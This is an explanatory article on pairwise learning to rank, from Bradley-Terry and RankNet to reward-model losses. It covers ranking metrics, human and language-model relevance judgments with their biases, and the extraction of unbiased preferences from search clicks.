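# Pairwise learning to rank: from RankSVM, RankBoost and RankNet to language-model reward models

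## The task: learning a score from comparisons

Learning to rank is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from examples how to put items in order. The items may be web pages that match a query, films for one viewer or products in a shop. In pairwise learning to rank, each example is a comparison showing that one item should come above another. Researchers developed most of the methods for web search between 1998 and 2010. Developers now train reward models, which score a language model's responses, with a loss that has the same form as the logistic loss in RankNet, a web ranker from 2005.

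### What a ranker does

A ranker starts with a query and a set of candidate items. For each candidate, it computes a feature vector, a list of numbers that describe the item and how well it matches the query. Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), gives some typical features: the number of words the query shares with the page, the number it shares with the page's title, and PageRank, which measures a page's importance from the links between pages. A scoring function turns each feature vector into one number, and the ranker sorts the candidates by that number. The simplest scoring function is a weighted sum of the features, and learning it means choosing the weights.

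The rest of this account uses a small example in which one query has four candidate pages, each with two features. An assessor has given each page a grade, an absolute label of its relevance, with 0 the worst.

| Page | Features | Grade | Score with weights (2, 1) | Score with weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

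Weights of (2, 1) produce the order A, B, C, D, which matches the grades. Weights of (1, 2) produce the order B, A, D, C, which puts the second-best page first.

A preference pair consists of two items for the same query and a record of which should rank higher. The grades here yield five pairs: A above B, A above C, A above D, B above C and B above D. C and D tie, so they form no pair. *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005), which introduced RankNet, gives the general count as the number of items with each grade times the number with a lower grade, summed over all grades. Here, that is 1 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 5.

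The score difference of a pair is the preferred item's score minus the other's. A positive difference means the ranker orders the pair correctly. With weights (1, 2), the pair "A above B" has a score difference of −1, and the other four differences are positive.

### Why learn from pairs

The first reason is that comparisons are often easier to get than absolute labels. Cohen, Schapire and Singer (1999), in *Learning to Order Things*, describe a mail program that shows its user a list of unread messages. The user opens the third one first. We can reasonably infer that this message should have ranked above the first two, but not that it is urgent or how urgent it is. In search, expert relevance labels were expensive, and Joachims observed that ordinary users seldom agree to give explicit feedback.

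Absolute labels also vary from one judge to the next. Cohen and colleagues point out that a film rating of 7 need not mean the same to every viewer. *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences* (Freund, Iyer and colleagues, 2003) adds that viewers often use completely different ranges of scores to express identical preferences. For example, one viewer might give two films 9 and 7 while another gives them 5 and 2, though both prefer the first film.

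The sort depends only on relative scores, so adding 100 to the score of every page in the example would not change the ranking. Burges, Shaked and colleagues therefore made their loss a function of score differences, so that any constant added to both scores cancels. They considered predicting the grades an unnecessarily hard problem when the user sees only the order. However, a query whose best page is mediocre can produce the same pairs as a query whose best page is perfect, and a ranker that trains only on pairs cannot tell the two cases apart.

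Comparisons can also contradict one another. A confused judge, or three judges with different tastes, may put U above V, V above W and W above U. Any score must get at least one of these wrong. Both Cohen and colleagues and Burges, Shaked and colleagues allowed such cycles in the feedback.

A system can learn from pairs without scoring each item. Cohen and colleagues learned a function that takes two items and returns a degree of preference between them, then looked for the ordering that agreed best with all its outputs. They proved that finding this ordering is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, so they used greedy approximations. A scoring function avoids this problem because preferences derived from scores cannot form a cycle, and sorting the items by score gives an ordering that agrees with all of them. It also needs fewer evaluations,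 a thousand for a thousand candidates instead of the 499,500 needed to compare every pair.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Statisticians had been working with paired comparisons long before search engines existed. Ralph Bradley came to them through taste tests, where, as Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains, no natural measuring scale is available and tasters judge more easily when they have few samples in front of them. The model that Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 gives each item i a positive strength π(i) and sets

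P(i beats j) = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j)).

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Writing s(i) for the logarithm of π(i) turns the formula into a function of a difference:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two items are equally strong. Ernst Zermelo had already proposed the model in the late 1920s for rating chess players. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty arguments that lead to the model and compares it with its best-known alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model. That model uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one and usually fits data about equally well.

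The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one number per item accounts for every comparison. Four items form six pairs, whose probabilities could all vary independently, but the model determines them from three free numbers because only the ratios of the four strengths matter. Odds therefore multiply. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.6, the odds are 1.5 each time, so A must beat C with odds of 2.25, a probability of about 0.69.

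That structure lets the model estimate preferences between items that were never compared. Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of one product. Tasters made 372 comparisons, but none between the third version and the fourth. With fitted strengths of 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, the model predicts that tasters would choose the third over the fourth about 62% of the time. Bradley tested the model's fit on these data and found no reason to doubt it. He reports that the model usually fitted well in food and consumer testing, and that when it failed, one product often had some characteristic the others lacked.

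The basic Bradley–Terry model cannot rank a web page that nobody has compared with anything, because each item's strength is a separate unknown. Computing the strength from the item's features solves this. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* describes a version by A. Springall in which the log strength is a weighted sum of measured variables. This is a linear scoring function, so it can also score new items.

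### Measuring a ranking

Joachims measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau. Let P be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q the number that they put in opposite orders. Then

tau = (P − Q) / (P + Q),

which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. In Joachims's example, one ranking of five documents is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other is 3, 2, 1, 4, 5. They disagree on three pairs (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3) and agree on the remaining seven, so tau is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. For a fixed list, raising tau and reducing the number of wrong pairs are the same thing.

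Tau charges as much for a mistake at the bottom of the list as for one at the top, where users actually look. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, started from two premises: a highly relevant document is worth more than a marginal one, and any document is worth less the further down it sits, because the user is less likely to reach it. Their measure adds up the value of the documents in the list, discounts each by the logarithm of its position, and divides by the best total possible. Dividing by the position itself, they thought, would be too steep a discount for users who are willing to keep reading. The usual name is NDCG, for normalized discounted cumulative gain. Web-search researchers mostly use the version in Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, where g(i) is the grade of the item at position i, typically from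 0 to 4, and T is the number of positions that count:

DCG@T = the sum, over positions i = 1 to T, of (2^g(i) − 1) / log(1 + i)

NDCG@T = DCG@T / (the highest DCG@T that any ordering of the items could reach).

In the four-page example, the numerators are 3 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C and D. With logarithms to base 2 (the base cancels in the ratio), the ideal order has a DCG of 3 + 1/1.585 = 3.63. The order B, A, D, C has a DCG of 1 + 3/1.585 = 2.89 and an NDCG of 0.80. The order A, C, D, B has a DCG of 3 + 1/2.322 = 3.43 and an NDCG of 0.94. The second order has the higher NDCG because the best page is on top, even though it gets two preference pairs wrong and the first order gets only one wrong.

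NDCG also depends on the choice of formula, so figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers computed them the same way. Järvelin and Kekäläinen originally used the grade itself as the value and divided by log i from the second position on. With base 2, the top two positions both keep full value, so the order B, A, D, C would get a perfect 1 even though it puts B above A.

### Why a loss replaces the count

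The natural aim for a pairwise method is to put as few pairs as possible in the wrong order. Freund and colleagues define their ranking loss as the share of pairs in the wrong order, with each pair weighted by its importance. Joachims notes that even when the score is a weighted sum of features, finding the weights that give the fewest wrong pairs is NP-hard.

The other difficulty is that the count doesn't show which way to change the weights. In the example, if the second weight is held at 1, no pair is wrong when the first weight is above 1, one pair (A and B) is wrong when it is between 0 and 1, two are wrong between −1 and 0, and four are wrong below −1. Most training uses gradient descent, which measures how the error changes as each weight changes, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. But the count is constant within each of these ranges, so its slope there is zero,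 and it jumps at the boundaries, where the slope doesn't exist. For example, a first weight of 0.5 is too low, but raising it to 0.6 leaves the count at one.

NDCG has the same defect, because it also depends on the scores only through the sorted order. *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (Burges, Ragno and Le, 2006) distinguishes the "target" cost, which people use to judge the finished system, from the "optimization" cost, which training minimizes. The optimization cost has to be tractable and should stay close to the target cost.

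Pairwise methods minimize a sum, over all preference pairs, of some function of the score difference d. The *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* lists the common choices for this function, including the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − d), used by Ranking SVM, and the pairwise logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−d)), used by RankNet.

| Score difference d | Wrong pair? | Hinge loss | Pairwise logistic loss |
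|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | yes | 3 | 2.13 |
| 0 | tie | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | no | 0 | 0.31 |
| 2 | no | 0 | 0.13 |

Both losses are convex, meaning that the curve never bends downwards, so with a linear scoring function training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. That guarantee does not hold for a neural network, but the losses still give it a usable slope. The logistic loss on the pair A and B falls from 0.97 at a first weight of 0.5 to 0.91 at 0.6, so gradient descent on this pair now raises the weight. The hinge loss is also never less than the number of wrong pairs, because each wrong pair adds at least 1 to the total, so a small total guarantees few wrong pairs.

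A second justification for the logistic loss is that minimizing it chooses the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. The loss is the negative logarithm of the model's probability that the preferred item wins, with the two scores as log strengths. Unanimous preferences are hard to fit this way. Page A never loses in the example, but no finite strength gives it a win probability of exactly 1. Scaling the weights from (2, 1) to (20, 10) lowers the loss without changing the ranking, and scaling them to (200, 100) lowers it further. Burges, Shaked and colleagues noticed this and declined to assume that underlying Bradley–Terry strengths exist, although they used the same probability formula.

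### The main works and the order of the steps

Freund, Iyer and colleagues (1998) presented RankBoost, which combines many weak rankings into one, at a conference. The full journal version appeared five years later. Cohen and colleagues published their paper in 1999, and in 2000 Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer published the large-margin method that Joachims applied to search clicks in 2002. Microsoft began the work that led to RankNet in 2004, according to Microsoft Research's retrospective *RankNet*, and published it in 2005. LambdaRank, which is designed to improve measures such as NDCG, followed in 2006. The first version of LETOR, a package of shared test data, dates from April 2007 (project page, Microsoft Research's *LETOR*, 2017). In 2010 Yahoo ran a public ranking contest, and Burges wrote the overview of the RankNet family.

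Building a ranker starts with judgments from paid assessors or logs of user clicks. The developer turns these into preference pairs, picks a scoring function and a loss, and trains the ranker. The developer then checks its results against grades for queries it has not seen, before releasing it to live users.

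## Collecting judgments from people: grades or pairs

Paid assessors judge search results by giving either grades or preferences. To grade, they see one page at a time and place it on a scale. To give a preference, they see two pages side by side and pick the better one for the query.

Grades take more explaining than pairs because each level needs a definition. TREC, an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, included a question-answering task in 2019. In that task, a grade of 4 meant a perfect answer with little extra information, and a 2 meant a passage that answered the question but concentrated on something else. Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020), in *Assessing top-k preferences*, later collected preferences on the same passages with much shorter instructions. Workers had to pick the better answer or, if the two were equally good, the one with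 less extraneous material.

### Turning grades into pairs

Grades can also train a pairwise method once the developer turns them into pairs, as in the four-page example. RankNet's training pairs came from grades. With k grades and n pages at each grade, there are n² × k(k − 1)/2 pairs of pages with different grades. For example, 15 pages spread evenly over five grades give 9 × 10 = 90 such pairs. The other 15 of the 105 possible pairs are ties, three within each grade.

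Grades lose more information when many pages get the same one. For the question "What foods contain high levels of iron?", the TREC assessors gave 55 passages the top grade. One passage lists nine kinds of food, while another explains what iron does in the body and names only red meat and egg yolks. A ranker trained on the grades learns nothing from the 1,485 pairs that these 55 passages form.

The conversion also drops the size of a difference. Unless the developer weights the pairs, a perfect page above a bad one counts the same as a perfect page above an excellent one. One wrong grade can also produce many wrong pairs. In the 15-page example, if an assessor marks one bad page as perfect, nine pairs reverse. Clarke and colleagues note that Kira Radinsky and Nir Ailon, after experiments with human subjects in 2011, called the validity of inferring preferences from grades "questionable".

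### Agreement and speed

*Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people find preferences easier to give than grades. The assessors were six Microsoft employees with experience of judging web pages, and the 51 queries came from Microsoft's search logs. Each query was paired with the top five pages from Yahoo, Google and Microsoft, an average of 11.9 different pages. Assessors either graded pages on a five-point scale from Bad to Perfect, chose between two pages, or did the same with the option of saying "definitely". Each assessor saw a query in only one of these forms, and at least two assessors judged each query in each form. Assessors comparing pages could not declare a tie, but they could mark a page as Bad, which removed it from later comparisons.

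When one assessor preferred a page, another made the same choice about 76% of the time. Agreement on grades was much lower in the middle of the scale, where a second assessor chose Good only 29% of the time that the first did. The two figures aren't comparable because a grading scale offers more ways to disagree than a preference does, so Carterette and colleagues turned the grades into preferences, breaking ties at random. Agreement was then about 66%.

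The random tie-breaking affects this comparison. They calculated that direct preferences would keep their lead if two assessors agreed on up to about 70% of the tied pairs, but would fall behind if agreement exceeded 80%. Agreement that high seems unlikely, because assessors agreed on only 76% of pairs overall and the tied pairs are probably harder than average. The "definitely" option added little because assessors used it inconsistently.

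Preferences were also faster, with a median of 2.87 seconds against 6.33 for a grade. Part of the gap arose because the winning page stayed on screen for the next comparison, so the assessor had often read it already. But when a page appeared for the first time, the median was still only 3.89 seconds.

### The cost of comparisons

A set of n pages has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 15 pages need 105 comparisons and 100 pages need 4,950. At the median speeds above, comparing every pair is quicker than grading each page only when there are five pages or fewer.

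Transitivity reduces the number of comparisons, because if an assessor prefers A to B and B to C, the developer can assume A ranks above C without asking. A sorting algorithm that relies on this needs roughly n log₂ n comparisons to sort n pages, or about 660 for 100. In the Microsoft study, over 99% of triplets were transitive. Removing bad pages early saves more comparisons, because one click places a page below every acceptable one. With both savings, 15 pages took about 40 comparisons.

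| Method for 15 pages | Judgments | Time at median speed |
|---|---|---|
| Grade each page | 15 | 95 seconds |
| Compare every pair | 105 | 301 seconds |
| Sort, removing bad pages | about 40 | about 115 seconds |

The developer therefore gets a full order of the acceptable pages for about a fifth more time than grading takes. Carterette and colleagues cut the number of comparisons further, to about n, by asking only about pairs that could change which of two search engines scored higher and stopping once the winner was certain. They warned that this method may not suit someone who needs judgments to train a ranker.

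The transitivity result comes from individual assessors judging whole queries, but crowdsourcing spreads the comparisons over many people, who may disagree. In *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, Yan, Craswell and colleagues (2022) simulated 100 items in a strict order, where the better item won each comparison with probability 0.75. The best of the four algorithms they tried used 599 to 759 comparisons per run and found the top item in only about half of the runs.

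### Finding only the top items

Few users read past the first results, so Clarke and colleagues used their comparisons to find the best five answers to each question. They started from the TREC grades, which covered 29,350 passages for 173 questions, and kept 2,673 passages as candidates, including lower-graded ones only for questions with fewer than five passages at the top grade.

With reliable assessors, a knockout tournament can then find the best k of c candidates in at most c + (k − 1)⌈log₂ c⌉ comparisons. Finding the best candidate takes c − 1 comparisons, and finding each later one takes few more because the next best must have lost to a candidate already chosen. For the 55 iron passages, finding the top five would take at most 79 comparisons.

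The procedure for crowd workers had more redundancy. Workers compared each candidate with at least seven others, and candidates that failed to win a majority were eliminated. This repeated until nine or fewer remained, and workers then compared all of the remaining pairs. The 15,349 comparisons cost $3,880, or about 25 cents each, and added 52% to the number of judgments from the original grading.

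In return, the new labels separated ranking systems better. Clarke and colleagues scored each system by how closely its results matched the ideal order, giving the most weight to the top results. On this measure, 76.5% of the pairs of systems differed significantly, against 71.7% with NDCG over the top three results. One system that used the neural language model BERT beat a traditional one by a significant 97% on the new measure, but its 15% lead on NDCG was not significant.

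The choice of a single best answer was less certain. The three researchers also picked a best answer for each question, and their pick matched the crowd's first choice on only 36% of questions, although it was in the crowd's top five on 82%. Yan and colleagues ran a similar procedure on 50 queries, with 10,697 comparisons at just under 36 cents each. They ran the final round twice, and the two rounds agreed on a best passage for only 22 of the queries. The collection also turned out to contain exact copies of some passages. For the ten queries where this gave a useful check, 9 of the 12 copies of a winning passage also reached the top five. Crowd preferences therefore seem to work well for finding a group of top answers, but much less well for ordering that group.

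### What grades can do that pairs cannot

Each grade applies to one page, so adding a page to a collection takes one more judgment. With preferences, someone has to compare the new page with pages already there. Researchers can also reuse grades to score later rankers if the collection covers what those rankers return. That condition may not hold. Yan and colleagues quote the organizers of a 2021 TREC track as saying that most of its queries had so many relevant passages that the collection was probably not reusable.

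Grades also record whether a query's best page is any good, which pairs leave out. This matters when deciding whether a search engine should show any result at all, or when averaging quality over many queries.

Standard evaluation measures also need grades, since precision, recall and the discounted gain behind NDCG are all defined over absolute judgments, as Carterette and Bennett point out in *Evaluation Measures for Preference Judgments*. The obvious measure for preferences is the share of pairs that the ranking puts in the right order, which is a rescaled Kendall's tau. In *Here or There*, a version that gave more weight to the top of the list correlated at 0.74 with NDCG across queries, and the two measures agreed on which of two search engines was better 87% of the time.

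### Language models as assessors

In 2023, researchers began testing language models as assessors in earnest. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), GPT-3.5 agreed with TREC assessors on 90% of the documents the assessors had judged non-relevant but only 50% of those they had judged relevant. Models soon improved, and Microsoft's Bing replaced human assessors with them for some of its production labels.

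Most of this work copied human grading. In *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) compared grading with pairwise choice, using GPT-4o as the judge. They collected grades with UMBRELA, an open reproduction of Bing's prompt. For pairwise choice, they asked the model about each pair twice, swapping the order, and counted a changed answer as a tie. A document's score was the number of comparisons it won.

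When human grades put one document in the best category for a query and another in the non-relevant category, the pairwise scores agreed with that order 91% of the time, compared with 79% for UMBRELA's grades. But UMBRELA's grades came closer to the human ranking of whole search systems. The table gives Kendall's tau between the order of systems under GPT-4o's labels and their order under NDCG with human grades.

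| GPT-4o's labels | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | TREC 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant or not | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Grades (UMBRELA) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Pairs | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

For comparison, two independent sets of human labels for an earlier TREC task produced a tau of 0.90. Arabzadeh and Clarke note that the test may favour grades, because the human standard also consists of grades.

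A high tau is also weak evidence that individual labels agree. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes the same pattern in several later studies, where models and people rank systems similarly but differ on individual documents. Errors on single documents can cancel out when averaged over many queries. A pairwise loss trains on each pair separately, so agreement on the order of documents is more relevant for training.

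Order effects are the main weakness of pairwise choice by models. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Swapping the two passages changed the models' choice in 24% to 45% of pairs. When the choice stayed the same, it matched the human ranking 85% to 93% of the time. The models' confidence did not help identify the pairs where the choice changed, because it exceeded 0.95 in both orders for about three-quarters of them. In an extreme case from *OSCAR* (2026), a model judging chatbot answers chose whichever came first in over 99% of judgments.

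Asking in both orders exposes the problem but doubles the number of calls to the model. Arabzadeh and Clarke used fewer than seven comparisons per document, which means up to 14 calls, compared with one for a grade. Sorting would need fewer calls than comparing every pair, but it relies on transitivity, and *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) reports that models' choices are less transitive when the model is small or the query needs complex reasoning.

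Grading by models has its own faults. The four models that Yu and colleagues tested gave 45% to 67% of passages a higher grade than the human assessor had, and only 5% to 12% a lower one. This inflation was uneven, so it would change the training pairs, whereas raising every grade by one would not. Non-relevant passages often moved up to the middle grades, where they tied with passages that deserved those grades. One model, Gemma, gave most non-relevant passages the top grade when the text of the query was inserted at the start. Order matters in grading too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had models score stories and summaries on several criteria at once, and the order of the criteria affected the scores in 58 of 60 tests.

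The evidence on prompt wording is less clear. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, tried 72 prompts and concluded that wording affects grades more than pairwise choices. Their GPT-4o results do not fit this conclusion well. The model's pairwise choices matched the human order 85% of the time with prompts written by language models but only 58% with prompts written by people, while its average agreement on grades was the same with both.

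A developer can also collect both kinds of judgment. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had a model score ten documents at a time, which yields 45 preferences per call, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to these preferences. The scores order the documents for one query but have no common scale across queries, so the model also answered five yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it answers the query directly. The questions are the same for every query, so the answers can be used to set the zero point and spread of each query's scores without changing the order within it. The correlation between a query's average score and the average grade from human annotators rose from 0.54 to 0.80.

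## Extracting preferences from search clicks

A search engine's users know what they wanted when they typed a query, whereas paid assessors have to guess. Users' clicks reveal some of what they wanted, for free. Preferences inferred from behaviour such as clicks or purchases, without asking for a rating, are called implicit feedback.

Clicks are easy to record. In the search engine that Joachims built, each link on the results page led to a proxy server, which logged the click and then forwarded the user to the linked page. The log, known as clickthrough data, holds the query, the results in the order the user saw them, and the links the user clicked.

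### Why a click is not a grade

Joachims argued against the simplest way to use clicks, which is to treat every clicked page as relevant and every other page as irrelevant. His data came from LASER, a search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon University's School of Computer Science. LASER had three retrieval functions that people judged to be of substantially different quality. If clicks marked relevant pages, the clicks for a better function should be nearer the top, because it should rank relevant pages higher. But over about 1,400 queries, the average rank of the clicked links was 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04 for the three functions. These differences are well within the margins of error of around 1.

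Joachims's explanation is that users look at only the first ten or so results and click on the most promising of those, even when the ranking is poor.

Clicks also reflect position bias, users' tendency to look at and click results because they are placed high, regardless of relevance. Radlinski and Joachims (2006), in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, measured this bias on a search engine for the arXiv archive of scientific papers. Users clicked the fifth result for only about 5% of queries. They clicked the fiftieth result more often than that when the researchers moved it to first or second place, although it was probably less relevant than the fifth.

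### Joachims's rule

Joachims proposed reading clicks as comparisons. Under this rule, a clicked result beats every unclicked result above it. In the paper's example, a user searched for "support vector machine" and clicked links 1, 3 and 7. This gives five preference pairs:

- link 3 above link 2
- link 7 above links 2, 4, 5 and 6.

The click on link 1 produces no pair because nothing is above it. The rule also doesn't order the three clicked links or produce pairs for links 8 to 10, which the user may never have seen.

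Extracting preferences from clicks assumes that users scan results from the top, so anyone who clicks link 3 has already seen link 2 and passed it over. The same inference applies to a mail user who opens the third message first. For search, it also requires the title and summary on the results page to give a fair idea of the page behind them.

### What eye tracking showed

To test the premise, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, recorded where people looked. They asked 34 Cornell undergraduates to use Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, and got usable eye-movement recordings from 29. A second phase recruited 22 new participants and produced usable recordings from 16. Six of those 16 saw Google's normal results, five saw the top two swapped, and five saw the whole page in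 reverse order. No participant suspected manipulation. Five judges then ordered the same results by relevance.

The premise that users look at the results above the one they click held reasonably well near the top of the page. Before clicking link 3, participants had looked at link 2 83% of the time and at link 1 74% of the time. The premise was weaker further down, since participants had looked at link 1 only 55% of the time before clicking link 5. They looked at the result just below the one they clicked about half the time.

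Part of the position bias remained even when people had seen both results. Participants looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked the first far more, only partly because Google's first result was better. With the top two swapped, the judges considered the second result on the page more relevant in 36 cases. Participants clicked only the first result in 10 of these and only the second in 7. When the first result was more relevant, the counts were 15 and 1. Joachims and colleagues attributed the bias toward the first result to trust in the search engine.

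Clicks also depended on the quality of the whole page. In the 2007 extension of the study, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues), people clicked on less relevant results when better ones were further down. The judges' average rank for a clicked result was 2.10 with the normal order and 2.45 with the reversed order.

The researchers compared the preferences produced by five extraction rules with the judges' preferences. In the table, the example user clicks link 3, then link 1, then link 5. The first two percentage columns use judgments of the summaries on the results page. The last column uses judgments of the full web pages and combines all three orders from the second phase.

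| Rule | Pairs in the example | Google's order, first phase | Reversed order | Full pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A click beats all unclicked results above | 3>2, 5>2, 5>4 | 81% | 83% | 78% |
| The same, using only the last click | 5>2, 5>4 | 83% | 85% | 81% |
| A click beats earlier clicks | 1>3, 5>3, 5>1 | 67% | 29% | 64% |
| A click beats an unclicked result just above | 3>2, 5>4 | 82% | 80% | 81% |
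| A click beats an unclicked result just below | 1>2, 3>4, 5>6 | 84% | 70% | 67% |

When two judges both had a strict preference, they agreed on about 90% of pairs in the first phase and 86% for full pages. Joachims's rule came fairly close to that level and did no worse when the order was reversed. However, the reversed figures come from few participants, and the margin of error for the third rule is 28 points.

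The last rule's 84% accuracy is misleading because its pairs always agree with the order on the page, and Google's order was mostly right. If users had blindly clicked the first link every time, the rule would still have been 62% accurate. The participants were young, well-educated and used to search engines, so the figures may differ for other people.

### How accurate pairs can reverse a ranking

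Joachims's rule has the opposite problem, because every pair it produces contradicts the order on the page. In the "support vector machine" example, reversing the ten links would satisfy all five pairs but put link 1, which the user clicked, at the bottom.

Suppose 100 people see page A ranked above page B. Seventy want A and 30 want B, and each of them clicks only the page they want. The 70 clicks on A produce no pairs, while the 30 clicks on B each produce the pair "B above A". Every recorded pair is correct for the user who made it, but a ranker trained on these pairs will put B first and disappoint most people. The accuracy figures above don't reflect this problem because they cover only the pairs the rule produces.

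Joachims added pairs that didn't come from users to the training set for the search engine Striver. For each clicked page, he added 50 pairs placing that page above randomly chosen candidates. Some of these pairs were probably wrong, but most should hold in a good ranking, and they kept the learned ranking fairly close to the original rankings.

Radlinski and Joachims (2005), in *Query Chains*, restricted the scoring function instead. Their ranker had 28 features recording whether the original search engine had put a page in its top 1, top 2 and so on down to its top 100. They required each of these features to have a weight of at least some positive minimum, because training could otherwise make the weights negative and reverse the original order. A page in first place has all 28 features and a page in hundredth place has only one, so the original order stands until the clicks give enough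 evidence to change it.

### Learning from a chain of queries

Both remedies still learn mainly from the few results near the top that users look at. If none of those is any good, clicks can't show which page should have been there. Radlinski and Joachims used the searches people try next, calling a series of queries for the same information a query chain. For example, users of the Cornell University Library's website often searched for "Lexis Nexus" before correcting it to "Lexis Nexis". If a user clicks a page after the second query, that page would probably have been a better answer to the first query than the results the user rejected.

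The researchers identified chains by grouping queries that came from the same IP address within half an hour. This rule was right for 91.6% of the query pairs they had labelled by hand. A trained classifier reached 94.3%, but they considered the gain too small to justify the extra computation.

The most reliable rule applied when the first query got no clicks. It ranked a page the user clicked later above the first query's top two results, and agreed with the judges 84.5% of the time. When the first query did get a click, the later page was ranked above the results the user had skipped, but agreement was only 68%. One possible reason, suggested in the 2007 extension, is that the user has to compare a page in front of them with results they only remember.

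Radlinski and Joachims collected 9,949 queries and 7,429 clicks from the library's website. Their rules produced 120,134 preference pairs, of which 45,610 could be derived without query chains. In a live comparison based on clicks, users preferred the ranker trained with chains on 392 queries and the original ranker on 239, with no preference on 579. When the ranker trained with chains was compared with one trained without them, users preferred the first on 211 queries and the second on 160.

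Query chains let the ranker learn about more pages, but they don't remove the reversal problem. The page a user finds later was usually far down the first query's results or missing from them, so most of these pairs also contradict the original order. The researchers therefore still needed the minimum weights.

### Swapping neighbouring results

A search engine can remove the one-sidedness at its source by changing what it shows. Radlinski and Joachims's 2006 method, FairPairs, works as follows:

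1. Divide the results into neighbouring pairs, choosing at random between (1, 2), (3, 4), … and (2, 3), (4, 5), ….
2. Swap the two results in each pair with probability one half.
3. When a user clicks the lower result of a pair, record a vote for it over the one above.

No result moves more than one place. In the earlier example, about 50 people now see A above B, and 15 of them click B. The other 50 see B above A, and 35 of them click A. A wins by 35 votes to 15. If only half the users look at the lower result, both counts halve and A still wins.

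The method assumes that clicks depend on how relevant the results are and not on which particular documents they are, so users must not skip a good page because they already know it. It also assumes that a result's own relevance affects its clicks more than the relevance of the result above it does. Radlinski and Joachims proved that, under these assumptions, comparing the two click rates gives the right order. They also proved that, with enough data on every pair, a learner that minimizes the number of pairs in the wrong order will find the ideal ranking if its scoring function can represent it.

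Radlinski and Joachims tested FairPairs on the arXiv search engine for about three months, with 44,399 queries. They sometimes swapped the fiftieth result with one of the top eight, assuming the fiftieth was less relevant. In the lower position of a pair, the fiftieth result got fewer clicks than the top result did in that same position, and the difference was significant for the first five pairs on the page. The second assumption also held, but a very poor result unexpectedly made users slightly less likely to click the one below it, probably because they gave up reading.

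FairPairs compares only results ranked close together. Comparing distant results would mean occasionally moving a low-ranked page up the list, which makes the ranking worse for the people who see it.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

A search engine can also correct the clicks afterwards, without changing its results. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, started from a simple model in which a user clicks a result if they look at it and find it relevant. The chance that they look, called the propensity p, depends only on the result's position. Weighting each click by 1/p, known as inverse-propensity weighting, makes up for the relevant results that users did not see.

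To judge a new ranking, they added up the ranks of the relevant results, so a lower total is better. The estimate from clicks is

estimated total = the sum, over clicked results, of (rank in the new ranking) / p(position where the user saw it).

Suppose 100 people see page A above page B. Everyone looks at the first position and half look at the second. Forty people would find A relevant and 60 would find B relevant, so A gets 40 clicks and B gets 30.

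| How the total is calculated | A first | B first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| True relevance | 40 × 1 + 60 × 2 = 160 | 40 × 2 + 60 × 1 = 140 | B first |
| Raw clicks | 40 × 1 + 30 × 2 = 100 | 40 × 2 + 30 × 1 = 110 | A first |
| Clicks divided by p | 40 × 1 + 60 × 2 = 160 | 40 × 2 + 60 × 1 = 140 | B first |

Each click on B counts as 1/0.5 = 2 clicks, which recovers the true totals. The estimate is correct on average for any new ranking if every relevant result had some chance of being seen.

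This fits pairwise training because a result's rank is one more than the number of results above it. Joachims and colleagues paired each clicked result with every other candidate for the query and multiplied the losses by 1/p. The pairs now include results below the click, which the original rule left out, so reversing the list no longer satisfies every pair.

The developer has to estimate p, but only the ratios between its values at different positions matter. One way to estimate these ratios is to swap the top result with a randomly chosen lower one in a small share of searches. If the top result gets a quarter as many clicks per search when it is in fifth place, then p for fifth place is about a quarter of p for first place.

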